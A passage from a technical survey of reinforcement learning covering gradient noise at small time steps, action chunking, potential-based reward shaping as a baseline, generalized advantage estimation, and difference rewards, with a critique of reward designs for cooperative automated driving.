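Tallec and colleagues compared the method with DDPG and deep Q-learning on five simulated tasks, averaging over five runs. It performed reasonably at every time-step size on Pendulum, Bipedal Walker and Ant. With small time steps, DDPG got worse on Ant and HalfCheetah, and its results on Pendulum became more variable. The Cartpole results were too noisy to interpret. On HalfCheetah, the new method's performance also depended on the time-step size. They suggest that the robot's alternative gaits, such as walking on its head, create jumps in the value function, which their theory excludes.

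Deep advantage updating makes the signal easier to learn but doesn't remove environment noise from the critic's training. When Park and colleagues compared it with PPO using safe repetition, PPO with safe repetition did better on most tasks and made about 17.6 times fewer decisions on average at the smallest time steps. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of repetition, because deep advantage updating builds on DDPG, not PPO.

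### Gradients that avoid the score

The methods so far leave the basic estimator alone or change only the critic. A *pathwise gradient* doesn't multiply a return by a random score. It asks how the return of the same trial would have changed if the parameters had been slightly different. For the single Gaussian action with reward c + βa + noise, write the action as a = θ + σε and hold ε fixed. Then

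dr/dθ = β

The offset and the noise disappear because neither depends on θ. With β = 0.01 and c = 1, one trial gives the exact gradient, while the score-based estimate without a baseline needed 10,002 trials to reach an SNR of 1.

For small time steps, Munos proposed a pathwise method whose variance falls to zero as the time step δ shrinks. Park and colleagues point out that it requires the gradient of the reward function. Many learners receive only the reward's value, and a reward that changes only when the agent reaches a goal has a gradient of zero almost everywhere.

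A *deterministic policy gradient* uses a learned critic to supply the missing slope. The policy μ(s) gives one action for each state, and the learner shifts that action in the direction in which the critic's advantage rate rises:

∇J = E[ ∫ ∇μ(s) · ∂A(s, a)/∂a dt ], evaluated at a = μ(s)

Random actions are still necessary, but only to teach the critic what happens near the current action. The policy update does not multiply later rewards by a score, so it avoids that source of noise. However, any error in the slope of the learned advantage rate biases the gradient.

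The critic can still be noisy. Cheng and colleagues showed that this happens when it learns from single short steps, and their method, published in 2025 and revised in 2026, therefore compares states L steps apart. Leaving out the discount, it trains the two functions so that

V(sₜ) ≈ Σ [r − A(s, a)] δ + V(sₜ₊L)

where the sum covers the L steps in between. The term A(s, a)δ is the gain or loss from departing from the current policy. Subtracting it allows the critic to learn from old trials with different actions. With L = 1, the method is nearly the same as deep advantage updating.

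The longer comparison helps because, as the interval lengthens, the random change in value grows more slowly than the predictable change. In the earlier example, the random change was ten times the predictable one over one step of 0.01 seconds, but over 100 steps both are about 1. Cheng and colleagues proved that if L grows as δ shrinks so that Lδ stays fixed, the variance of the critic's gradient remains bounded and its signal doesn't vanish.

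The first tests of the deterministic method used one-dimensional linear systems with quadratic rewards. At a step of 0.001, a competing method that used the known form of the solution learned faster. At 0.00001, the competing method deteriorated, while the deterministic method, with L = 100, remained stable. When neural networks had to learn the solution without knowing its form, the deterministic method beat a stochastic policy-gradient method at every step size tested.

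On Pendulum, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, the deterministic method did best in most settings, and its lead grew as steps got smaller and random forces got stronger. DDPG also improved when it compared values several steps apart, but it still learned slowly. Deep advantage updating learned more slowly than the new method when steps were small and noise was strong, which supports the explanation based on one-step comparisons. These robot experiments show that longer comparisons help, though some settings had only three runs. They don't directly test the theorem, because L varied between 2 and 10 instead of growing to keep Lδ fixed.

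### Committing to a sequence of actions

In *action chunking*, the policy plans several actions at once, and the controller carries them out before the policy plans again. Unlike repetition, this allows the actions to differ, so a robot arm can accelerate and brake within one chunk. The effect on gradient noise depends on the number of independent random choices, which falls if the policy draws the whole sequence with one random choice but not if it adds fresh noise to every planned action.

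*Action Chunking Proximal Policy Optimization with Feedback Correction* (2026) takes the second approach. The policy outputs a sequence of mean actions, and the controller draws each executed action from a Gaussian around its mean. The method computes one advantage for the whole chunk, using an ordinary critic that takes only the state as input. The critic's intermediate predictions cancel, so a longer chunk relies more on sampled rewards and less on the critic. This reduces bias but adds variance, so chunking doesn't necessarily make the policy gradient less noisy. For tasks that need quick reactions, a second version adds a correction at every step.

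Other methods learn the value of a complete chunk. *Value-Guided Adaptive Action Chunking for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this carries information about later rewards back through several steps at once, and that consistent behaviour within a chunk can improve exploration. *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking* (2025) tested this approach on OGBench, a set of goal-reaching tasks with recorded data. After a million training steps on this data, one version succeeded in 38% of attempts on average. Another million steps with new experience raised this to 86%. On the two hardest groups of tasks, success rose from 4% to 53% and from 1% to 77%. The chunking methods finished ahead of every earlier method in the comparison.

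Better exploration can't fully explain why action chunking helps. *Three Steps at a Time* (2026) added chunks of three actions to contrastive reinforcement learning, which learns to reach goals by distinguishing states that follow an action from states that don't. With fixed recorded data, where the learner does no exploring, performance rose by 31.7% on manipulation tasks and by 69.4% on noisy or exploratory data. Chunking also helped when the learner collected its own data. These results suggest that chunking improves learning from data, but they don't measure the SNR of a policy gradient.

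### When robots decide less often

A lower decision rate can help a robot for reasons unrelated to gradient noise. In *Tune to Learn*, Bronars, Park and Agrawal (2026) trained policies in simulation to reach targets with a robot arm, then ran them on a real arm without further training. Across a range of settings for the arm's motor controller, 21.8% of runs ended in jitter at 100 decisions a second, compared with 5.0% at ten a second. The largest drop came between 50 and 20 decisions a second. They attribute the improvement to the joints having time to settle before the next command, so the policy reacts less to brief movements that did not occur in simulation.

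In table tennis, the harm from deciding less often was clearer. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control via Feasible Action Mapping* (Richter, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) reduced a simulated robot's rate from 31.25 to 7.8 decisions a second, so each decision fixed the arm's movement for 128 milliseconds instead of 32. The best of five controllers only roughly kept its performance and the other four lost more, although the reward came only at the end of each rally attempt and fewer decisions should have made it easier to tell which ones mattered. How well a robot performs with fewer decisions depends on how much each decision can specify. The best controller let the policy choose both a position and a velocity for each joint, always within physical reach, while the others offered less control over the movement or allowed targets that the arm couldn't reach.

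Results from imitation learning, where a policy copies recorded demonstrations, are also a reason to avoid committing to long action sequences. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied four simulated and two real tasks. Carrying out long sequences without checking the state mainly helped policies that saw only a short stretch of the past, because the demonstrators' actions depended on earlier events. Among policies that saw enough of the past, those that reacted most often did best.

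## Potential-based shaping and its effect on the gradient

Unlike repeating actions, adding a critic or subtracting a baseline, *reward shaping* adds to the designer's original reward. The addition could be a bonus for every lane a car moves towards its exit. A badly chosen bonus can change the task.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a kind of bonus that avoids this danger. The designer chooses a function Φ(s), the *potential*, which assigns a number to every state, such as the car's closeness to its exit lane. Instead of rₜ, the learner then gets

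r′ₜ = rₜ + γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)

They proved that, for any Φ, r′ and r have exactly the same optimal policies. Conversely, they proved that any other change of this type, apart from rescaling the reward, makes a worse policy optimal in some task, so a designer who wants to use one has to know more about the task.

### Why the bonuses cancel

Suppose a trial passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_N. The discounted sum of the shaping terms is

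[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᴺ⁻¹[γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_N₋₁)] = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

When the shaping rewards are summed over an episode, every potential between the first and the last cancels, because it appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the terms for the first and last states remain. The starting state does not depend on the policy, so if the term for the last state is zero, shaping changes the expected return of every policy by the same amount and their ranking stays the same.

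Starting the same sum from any state gives V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s) and Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s) for every policy, so the advantage Q − V does not change. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, adds that near-optimal policies therefore stay near-optimal.

The cancellation also explains why a car can't gain from weaving between lanes. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) clarifies that single steps around a loop can earn a positive bonus, but no policy can raise its total by looping.

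In a task that never ends, the last term vanishes if γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, because γᴺ shrinks to zero. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) points out that this holds whatever the task's dynamics. Tasks that end need an extra condition.

### The potential at the end of a trial

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which shaping makes the learner prefer the worse action. In a state with potential 0, the learner chooses between two actions that end the trial. The first gives a reward of 0 and leads to a state with potential 1,000. The second gives a reward of 100 and leads to a state with potential 10. With shaping, the rewards become 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the learner prefers the first action whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

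Setting Φ(s_N) = 0 wherever a trial stops fixes this. Both shaping terms are then 0, and the second action is again better by 100. Grześ had earlier proposed setting the last shaping *reward* to zero instead, but this does not work because the same imbalance can arise one step before the end. The rule also applies when a time limit stops the trial. The car's final state then has a potential of zero, though it keeps its usual potential in trials that pass through it.

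Setting Φ(s_N) to a nonzero constant is safe only if there is no discount or all trials have the same length. Otherwise γᴺΦ(s_N) depends on the trial length N, and a positive constant rewards the car for finishing sooner.

### With full returns, shaping is a baseline

A policy-gradient learner multiplies each score by the reward-to-go. Starting the sum at step t and setting the final potential to zero gives

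G′ₜ = Gₜ − Φ(sₜ)

The state sₜ is known before the controller draws its action, so Φ(sₜ) is a baseline. On every trial, a learner that adds the shaping terms to its rewards computes exactly the same gradient estimate as one that keeps the original rewards and subtracts Φ(sₜ) from the returns. Shaping can therefore remove the offset, as any state baseline can, but it can't remove noise from events after the action.

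Several papers contain this result. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, observed that summing the shaped rewards gives the original return minus a baseline. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, proved that potential-based shaping does not change the expected update. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) derives the undiscounted version for language models that learn from demonstrations.

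When rewards are sparse, potential-based shaping doesn't give a failed trial a higher return for getting closer to the goal. Suppose a car gets a reward of 1 for reaching its exit lane and 0 otherwise, and Φ is positive and rises as the car gets closer. One car crosses two lanes before time runs out, and another starts in the same state but never leaves its lane. Shaping rewards the first car for its progress, but the potential drops to zero at the end of the trial, so the last step removes that gain. Both cars finish with a discounted total of −Φ(s₀). The estimator multiplies the score of each decision by −Φ(sₜ), so the first car's later decisions are penalized more because they were made closer to the exit lane. These contributions cancel when averaged over all possible trials, but in a batch of failures they add noise to the gradient estimate.

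Gupta and colleagues also proved that shaping can increase the variance. For a single decision with positive rewards, it does so if Φ is more than twice the reward of every action. This follows from the parabola for baselines, whose lowest point is b*. Using no baseline is the same as using a baseline of 0, so when b* is positive, a potential reduces the variance only if it lies between 0 and 2b*. In the coin toss between accelerating and holding, b* is 90.25. A potential of 90.25 removes all the noise, but a potential of 200 makes the variance about 1.5 times what it was without shaping. *PhysEDA* (2026), on learning to design electronic circuits, states more loosely that a potential reduces the variance if it correlates with the return and adds to it if it is unrelated.

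Ng and colleagues' work suggests that the ideal potential is the value function of the best policy. Gupta and colleagues note that this value function can be a poor baseline for a policy that is still bad, because its values are much higher than the returns that policy gets.

The equivalence requires a potential that depends only on the state, or on the state and the time. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reviews extensions to time-varying potentials, which preserve the optimal policies, and to action-dependent potentials Φ(s, a). With an action-dependent potential, the shaped return is Gₜ − Φ(sₜ, aₜ). The potential then acts as an action-dependent baseline, which biases the gradient unless the learner corrects for it.

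### The corresponding result for Q-learning

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed something similar for Q-learning with a table of action values, two decades before Gupta and colleagues' proof. He compared a learner that receives shaping rewards and starts from a table Q₀(s, a) with one that receives only the original rewards but starts from Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s).

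If both have the same experiences, they make the same updates. Q-learning changes an entry in proportion to its prediction error, which for the shaped learner is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)

Grouping each potential with the Q-value for the same state turns the shaped learner's error into the unshaped learner's error, with Q + Φ in place of Q. If the unshaped learner's values start higher by Φ(s) and both learners see the same experience, their first errors are equal. Both tables then change by the same amount, so they still differ by Φ(s) and the next errors are equal too. Since Φ(s) is the same for all actions in a state, any rule that chooses actions by the differences between their values works identically for both learners. This includes the usual methods of exploration, such as taking a random action with a small fixed probability. Wiewiora concluded that a learner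 with a table should set its initial values to Φ instead of shaping the reward.

Shaping can still be useful in Q-learning, because initial values strongly affect exploration. In tasks with a goal, a learner whose initial values are too low can need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find the goal. With optimistic initial values and deterministic dynamics, polynomial time is enough, because the learner tries new actions when those it has tried turn out worse than estimated. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) cites evidence that how fast a learner with random exploration improves depends on how its initial values compare with the potential, not on shaping itself. It also cites a proof that shaping does help some learners that build a model of the task.

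REINFORCE has no table of values in which to store such optimism between trials, so it has to use the information in Φ some other way.

### What a shorter horizon changes

The bonuses cancel only if the learner adds up all of them. A learner that counts only the next few shaped rewards keeps the credit for progress that the last step would cancel. It also leaves out most of the later noise, but it may get the wrong gradient.

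It gets the right one if Φ is the exact value function V of the current policy. In that case

E[ r′ₜ | sₜ ] = E[ rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) | sₜ ] − V(sₜ) = 0

in every state, by the definition of V. Later shaped rewards therefore have an average of zero whatever the car does now, and only the immediate one depends on the current action. Dropping the later ones loses no signal. Schulman and colleagues describe this as turning a delayed response to an action into an immediate one.

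Real value functions are inexact, so they proposed a compromise, *generalized advantage estimation* (GAE). It shapes the reward with a learned V and then sums the result with a steeper discount γλ, where λ is between 0 and 1:

Âₜ = r′ₜ + γλ r′ₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² r′ₜ₊₂ + …

The learner multiplies each score by Âₜ, the sum of shaped rewards discounted by γλ. At λ = 1 the potentials cancel, leaving the return minus V(sₜ), which is the return with an ordinary baseline. At λ = 0 only one shaped reward remains, and any error in V enters the gradient directly. For values of λ between these, rewards more than about 1/(1 − γλ) steps away contribute little to the sum. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.96 that is about 20 steps, compared with 100 for γ alone.

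The task with ten choices in a row, where the reward is 1 only if all are right, shows how much the horizon matters. The controller gets each choice right with probability ½, and there is no discount. The best policy's value function is 1 until the first mistake, while the current policy's starts at 1/1,024 and doubles with every right choice. Both fall to 0 after a mistake.

| Potential | Shaped rewards counted | Average estimate | Trials needed for an SNR of 1 |
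|---|---|---|---|
| None | All later ones | 0.0049 | 1,023 |
| Value of the best policy | All later ones | 0.0049 | about 20,000 |
| Value of the current policy | All later ones | 0.0049 | 829 |
| Value of the current policy | Own step only | 0.0049 | 30 |
| Value of the best policy | Own step only | 0.4995 | fewer than 1 |

With full returns, the best policy's value function is the poor baseline that Gupta and colleagues warned about. Almost every trial fails, which multiplies the score of every decision up to the first mistake by −1, whether the decision was right or wrong. The current policy's value function helps slightly with full returns. When each score is multiplied only by the shaped reward of its own step, the current policy's value function gives an unbiased estimate that needs 30 trials instead of 829.

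The gradient estimate in the last row is heavily biased, with an average a hundred times the true gradient, but the bias is in a useful direction. A right choice gets a reward of 0 and the first wrong one gets −1, so a failed trial shows exactly which choice to avoid. Learning is therefore almost trivially easy with a short horizon, although the same potential makes it twenty times slower with full returns.

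Schulman and colleagues tested intermediate values of λ with TRPO. For pole balancing, averaged over 21 runs, the best results came with γ between 0.96 and 0.99 and λ between 0.92 and 0.99. For a simulated biped learning to walk in 3D, averaged over nine runs, they came with γ between 0.99 and 0.995 and λ between 0.96 and 0.99. The biped made 100 decisions a second and reached a stable gait after the equivalent of 5.8 days of experience. On a four-legged robot, λ = 0.96 beat both λ = 0 and a baseline that did not depend on the state. When the biped had to stand up from the ground, λ = 0.96 and λ = 1 did about equally well, so the shorter horizon didn't always help.

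"High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation" reports that λ = 0 caused too much bias and performed poorly. The best λ was usually well below the best γ, probably because lowering λ biases the gradient only to the extent that the value function V is wrong, while any γ below 1 biases it even if V is perfect. This comparison treats the undiscounted return as the real goal.

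### Supplying the potential in advance

A critic has to learn its values from trials, and in a sparse task it has almost nothing to learn from until the first success. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, instead supply a guess h(s) of the best policy's value function before training starts. An engineer can write it down, or an algorithm can estimate it from recorded data. Their method, HuRL, gives the learner a new task with

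reward r + (1 − λ)γ h(s′) and discount λγ

At λ = 1 this is the original task. At λ = 0 the learner looks one step ahead and relies on h to estimate all later reward. HuRL is equivalent to shaping the reward with h, shortening the discount to λγ, and then adding a second potential-based term that uses the shorter discount. The idea is the same as GAE with h in place of the learned value function, except that GAE shortens the horizon only in the policy update, while HuRL shortens it for the whole algorithm, including any critic. HuRL raises λ during training, so the influence of h fades.

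The loss from using HuRL has two parts. One is the learner's failure to solve the easier task, which shrinks as the horizon gets shorter. The other is the bias from solving that task instead of the original one, which is zero if the heuristic h is exactly the best policy's value function. Adding a constant to h changes neither part, so only the differences in h between states matter. In a chain of ten states, a random policy's values worked well as a heuristic because they rose and fell in the same places as the best policy's values. With a short-sighted policy's values, the learner went to the wrong end of the chain at λ = 0.5, although the short-sighted policy got a higher return from the starting state than the random one.

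The method also works better with heuristics that underestimate. If h is too high in some state, a learner with a short horizon is drawn to that state until λ rises. In Q-learning, by contrast, optimism helps exploration, because the learner visits states whose values are too high and eventually corrects them. Whether a potential should err high or low therefore depends on whether the learner checks it against later rewards.

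The experiments used SAC with 30 random seeds per setting. In a sparse-reward task, a robot arm got −1 per step until it reached a target, and the heuristic was based on the distance to the target. Ordinary SAC and SAC with potential-based shaping both struggled to learn, while HuRL quickly reached the best performance. HuRL also learned faster on four other simulated robots, with heuristics learned from recorded data. However, the gain on HalfCheetah was small, and HuRL may have settled on a worse solution on Swimmer.

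HuRL's benefit seems to need both the heuristic and the shorter horizon. Shortening the horizon without a heuristic brought no improvement over a policy that started by imitating the same data. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, keeping the heuristic but lengthening the horizon by raising λ above 0.98 reduced performance. Plain shaping did worse than no shaping, which the researchers attribute partly to SAC's sensitivity to the changed scale of the rewards and values. They tuned the schedule for λ separately for each task and heuristic, so the comparison somewhat favours HuRL.

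### A head start for the critic

Many practical algorithms, including PPO, combine a critic with a λ below 1. Ordinary potential-based shaping can help them without any change to the discount. Suppose the critic learns a function V′ for the shaped task. The quantity that GAE sums is then

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γV′(s′) − V′(s)

which is the same as using the original reward with the critic Φ + V′. Shaping is therefore equivalent to adding Φ to the critic's output, much as it is equivalent to adding Φ to the initial table in Q-learning.

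At the start of training, V′ is often close to zero, so Φ serves as the critic. A car can then get credit for approaching its exit lane before it has ever reached that lane. This helps because, with λ below 1, the reward at the end of the trial has little effect on the credit given to early decisions. If Φ is misleading, the car learns the wrong thing at first. As V′ improves, it corrects Φ, and the benefit of shaping fades. If the critic is perfect both with and without shaping, shaping does not change the gradient estimate.

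A good potential also leaves the critic less to learn, since it only has to learn V′ = V − Φ. If Φ were exactly V, V′ would be zero everywhere. For a grid where every step gives a reward of −1 and an attempted move succeeds 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues used minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which is roughly minus the number of steps needed. For a grid where the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, the potential also depended on how many flags it had already collected. They reported that both kinds of potential made learning substantially faster.

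With neural networks, the result also depends on whether V − Φ is easier to approximate than V. A potential with sharp edges could make V − Φ harder for the critic to learn. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023) cautions that choices such as the network's form and the exploration method can keep a learner from reaching the optimal policy in reasonable time, even though shaping leaves that policy unchanged.

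### The discount factor at small time steps

Potential-based shaping can seem to punish progress if the designer makes decisions more frequent without adjusting γ. Suppose the car's potential is 10 and rises by 2 per second as it approaches the exit lane. The table gives the shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for one step.

| Decisions per second | γ per step | Φ(s′) when approaching | Term when approaching | Term when Φ stays at 10 |
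|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 10.2 | +0.098 | −0.1 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 10.02 | −0.0802 | −0.1 |
| 100 | 0.999 | 10.02 | +0.010 | −0.010 |

Splitting the shaping term into γ[Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] − (1 − γ)Φ(s) explains the middle row. The first part is the discounted change in potential, here 0.0198. The second part subtracts 0.1 because of the discount, and it doesn't shrink with the time step unless γ moves closer to 1. Rescaling γ with δ, which the rest of the task already requires, makes both parts shrink together and makes the term positive again.

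The theorem still holds in the middle row if the learner uses the same γ. The car loses less reward by approaching the lane than by staying put, and with full returns the shaping acts only as a baseline. But the wrong sign on the shaping reward can hurt a Q-learner whose values start at zero, because an action that brought the car closer gets a lower estimated value than one it has never tried. It can also distort an estimate that uses a short horizon and no trained critic.

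*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines this kind of problem and proposes shifting the potential by a constant. Subtracting 10 from Φ in the middle row gives a shaping reward of 0.99 × 0.02 − 0, or +0.0198. The optimal policies stay the same as long as the potential at the end of a trial stays zero. A negative potential, such as minus the distance to a goal, causes the opposite error. At Φ = −10 and γ = 0.99, standing still earns +0.1, and moving away to Φ = −10.02 still earns +0.0802.

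A more serious mistake is to rescale the learner's discount but not the one in the shaping term. *Learning to Run with Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Demonstrations from Video Data* (2020) states that the two must be equal. If the learner uses 0.999 and the shaping term 0.99, the potentials no longer cancel in the sum, and a penalty of 0.009 × Φ(s′) remains at every step. At a potential of 10, the penalty is 0.09 per step, more than four times the car's reward for progress. This gives the car a lasting reason to stay where the potential is low. No baseline can remove the penalty, because it depends on the state the car's actions lead to.

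Han and colleagues also argue that shaping is too weak to fix a low SNR at high frequencies, because traffic hardly changes in a tenth of a second and Φ(s′) is almost equal to Φ(s). But if the task's reward is a rate per second, the reward per step shrinks by the same factor as the change in potential. Going from 10 to 100 decisions a second cuts the reward per step from 0.09 to 0.009 and the change in potential from 0.2 to 0.02, and dividing all the rewards by ten doesn't affect the SNR. If the designer instead keeps the task's reward at 0.09 per step, the shaping term becomes relatively smaller, but multiplying Φ by a constant corrects this.

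The SNR of a full-return estimate falls as the time step shrinks because more random scores multiply the same later noise. Shaping with full returns can't prevent this, whatever the size of Φ, because it is only a baseline. Shaping with a shorter horizon can, but λ then needs rescaling as well. With λ = 0.96, the horizon is two seconds at ten decisions a second and γ = 0.99, but about a quarter of a second at 100 decisions a second and γ = 0.999.

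Han and colleagues' objection is strongest for a learner that considers one step at a time in a noisy environment. As δ shrinks, the predictable change in Φ becomes smaller relative to the change caused by random forces, as with a one-step critic, unless the learner sums the differences over a fixed stretch of time.

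## Rewards for change and for individual contribution

A *differential reward* rewards a controller for the change in a state's merit from one step to the next, for example for moving closer to the exit lane. A *difference reward* gives one member of a team the reward the team received minus what the team would have received at the same moment without that member's action. Designers use differential rewards to make an action's effect visible at once, and difference rewards to separate that effect from the effects of everyone else's actions.

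### The case for rewarding change

Han and colleagues proposed a "differentiated" reward for cooperative driving in February 2025 and extended it to a hybrid differential reward in November. They argue that a car that accelerates for a tenth of a second travels only 0.005 metres farther than one that holds its speed, so a reward that depends on the next state is almost the same for both actions. Random variation in traffic is larger than this difference and hides it. They consider potential-based shaping too weak for the same reason, and conclude that the reward should depend directly on the action.

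The hybrid reward has two terms. The first uses a potential that rises as a car nears the end of the road and is highest in the lane the car needs. With the settings in the November experiments, it is

Φ = exp(−d² / (2 × 60²)) / (n + 1)

where d is the distance to the end in metres and n is the number of lanes between the car and its target lane. In the target lane, Φ rises from about 0.0002 at 250 metres to 0.61 at 60 metres and 1 at the end. The reward is the rate at which Φ changes, computed as the car's velocity times the slope of Φ. (The printed formula for the sideways slope has the wrong sign, but the published maps of the reward show the intended direction.)

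The second term is a bonus that equals 1 for accelerating or holding a speed of at least 28 m/s, and 0 otherwise. The potential term has a weight of 0.9 and the bonus has a weight of 0.1. The full reward multiplies the weighted sum by 10 and adds terms for average traffic speed, imminent collisions and frequent lane changes.

The table shows both terms for a car 60 metres from the end, travelling at 18 m/s and one lane away from its target. It uses the speed just after the action and, as in the February version, counts a lane change as a sideways velocity of 1.

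| Action | Potential term | Bonus | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed, keep lane | 0.0910 | 0 | 0.082 |
| Accelerate at 1 m/s², keep lane | 0.0915 | 1 | 0.182 |
| Hold speed, move towards the target lane | 0.243 | 0 | 0.218 |
| Hold speed, move away from the target lane | −0.061 | 0 | −0.055 |

The potential term clearly separates good lane changes from bad ones. But for a car that keeps its lane, the term is proportional to speed, so accelerating raises it by only 0.6%. An ordinary reward for speed rises by the same percentage. The bonus therefore accounts for nearly all of the difference in reward between accelerating and holding speed.

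### Testing the premises

The 0.005-metre figure is correct, but the action also makes the car 0.1 m/s faster. If the car keeps that extra speed, it will be about a metre further ahead after ten seconds. An action affects the whole return, so the next reward is decisive only for a learner that looks one step ahead.

A small difference between rewards also doesn't imply a low SNR, which depends on the size of the difference relative to the noise. As evidence of a low SNR, Han and colleagues show that changes in reward from one step to the next are much smaller than the spread of the reward itself. This doesn't show how noisy the gradient is, because it compares different moments rather than different actions at the same moment, and because a value function can predict part of the spread.

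The design's main reward term is a change in potential, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that potentials give too weak a signal. At ten decisions per second, expressing the change as a rate per second multiplies it by 10, and its weight in the full reward multiplies it by another 10. This increases the term's influence relative to the other terms, but scaling up a whole reward does not change its SNR.

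The bonus, by contrast, can raise the SNR because it creates a large, immediate difference between actions, but it does so by changing the objective. It is not a difference in potentials, so the invariance theorem doesn't cover it. A car behind slower traffic at 15 m/s gets no bonus for holding a steady speed, but would earn one at every second step by alternating between accelerating and braking.

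The theorem doesn't fully cover the potential term either. Han and colleagues prove invariance for γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), but the term they compute leaves out γ. More importantly, no other term in their full reward refers to the target lanes, so if the potential term left the optimal policies unchanged, the cars would have no incentive to reach them.

The term can give them a reason because Φ is not zero at the end of the road. Without a discount, the rates over a trip in one lane add up to ten times the total rise in Φ. A car that drives the whole road in its target lane receives about 10, and a car that stays one lane away receives about 5. The term therefore works as a bonus, spread over the trip, for leaving the road in the target lane.

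In the February paper, Han and colleagues give a different justification. They argue that in steady traffic, under two proportionality conditions, their reward is equivalent to reward centering, which other researchers had already found effective. From these conditions they derive that adding the new term leaves the average centered reward approximately unchanged. But rewards with the same average can still lead to different learning, and in their own experiments the two rewards produced very different policies.

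### What the driving experiments show

Both papers simulate traffic on a 250-metre, four-lane, one-way road with automated and human-driven cars. The automated cars make ten decisions a second and must reach the lane for turning left, turning right or going straight.

In February, Han and colleagues reported results for QMIX, an algorithm that learns action values for a team. With the differentiated reward, 89% to 97% of automated cars reached their target, depending on the share of cars that were automated. The figures were 61% to 70% with a centered reward and 30% to 49% with an ordinary one.

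The ordinary reward was a weak comparison, though. When three quarters of the cars were automated, traffic under the policy trained with it averaged 0.16 m/s, even though it rewarded speed. Training had evidently failed for a more basic reason than subtle differences between actions. The published learning curves don't help compare the final policies, because they plot each reward's own total, with the differentiated reward on a separate axis.

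The November experiments used QMIX, MAPPO (a version of PPO for teams), MADDPG (a version of DDPG for teams) and Monte Carlo tree search, which plans by simulating possible futures. Han and colleagues found that the hybrid reward gave the best overall traffic score with all four. With QMIX, the score levelled off after about 600,000 training steps and collisions fell to nearly zero. With MAPPO, only the hybrid reward produced an effective cooperative policy. MADDPG was unstable with every reward, but the hybrid reward still did best. With the hybrid reward, tree search needed fewer simulations to reach a given score.

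These results show that the complete hybrid reward was easier to learn from on this road, but not that a higher gradient SNR was the reason. The November paper doesn't measure that SNR, compare control frequencies or test the two terms separately. QMIX and tree search don't use a policy gradient, so less noise in that gradient can't explain their improvement. A simpler explanation covers all four methods: the hybrid reward gives the cars feedback at every step on whether they are getting closer to the right lane. This is especially useful to a tree search that can't simulate far enough ahead to reach the end of the road. The MAPPO result is also consistent with less gradient noise, but the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

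Centering the hybrid reward made it much worse. With QMIX, collisions rose again late in training, and with MADDPG they reached 0.145 per hour, far more than with any other reward. Han and colleagues suggest that subtracting the average disrupts the signal in the reward. But subtracting the same number from every reward leaves the differences between actions unchanged, so this can't be the whole explanation.

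Centering may have changed the task. A car driving at 18 m/s in its target lane gains an average of 0.072 per second from the potential term, but less than that throughout the first half of the road. Centering makes the term negative there, which could again make crashing worthwhile. Nobody has tested this explanation. An estimate of the average that changes during training could also have caused the problem.

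### Removing the noise from teammates

The automated cars in these experiments share one reward, so each car's gradient estimate also contains noise from the other cars' choices. Difference rewards address this problem, and Han and colleagues suggest counterfactual reasoning for future work.

Suppose each of N cars draws a number aᵢ from a Gaussian with mean θᵢ = 0 and variance 1, and the team's reward is the sum of these numbers. With the shared reward, the first car's gradient estimate is

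ĝ = a₁ (a₁ + a₂ + … + a_N)

The gradient estimate ĝ has an average of 1 and a variance of N + 1, so with 20 cars the SNR is about 0.05. If the first car had chosen 0, the team would have received a₂ + … + a_N. Subtracting this *counterfactual* reward from the actual reward leaves ĝ = a₁², which has the same average but a variance of 2, so the SNR is ½ for any number of cars.

The subtracted reward is a baseline. It depends on the teammates' actions, but each car makes its random choice independently, so the first car's score still averages to zero whatever the others do. A baseline that depends only on the state can't remove the noise from the teammates' actions.

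Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer described the idea in terms of signal and noise in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* (1999). They called their version the "wonderful life utility", after the film in which a man sees the world as it would have been without him. The subtracted term, the team's reward without the agent, doesn't depend on the agent's own action, so if changing that action raises the agent's reward, it raises the team's reward by the same amount.

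One experiment tested this with 168 agents who each choose one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night is most valuable when six agents attend, and less valuable with fewer or more. The best solution sends six agents on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh. Agents reached the best result with either reward, but with the shared reward they took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as with the difference reward. In a variant where only one night counted, they took five times as long with the shared reward.

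A third scheme divided each night's value equally among those who attended. This gave each agent a clear individual reward, but performance got worse over time because agents gained by joining a crowded night even when their presence lowered its total value. Therefore, an individual reward must be aligned with the team's goal as well as less noisy. These agents learned the value of each night instead of using a policy gradient, so the experiment supports the noise argument but doesn't measure the SNR of a gradient.

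### Choosing the comparison

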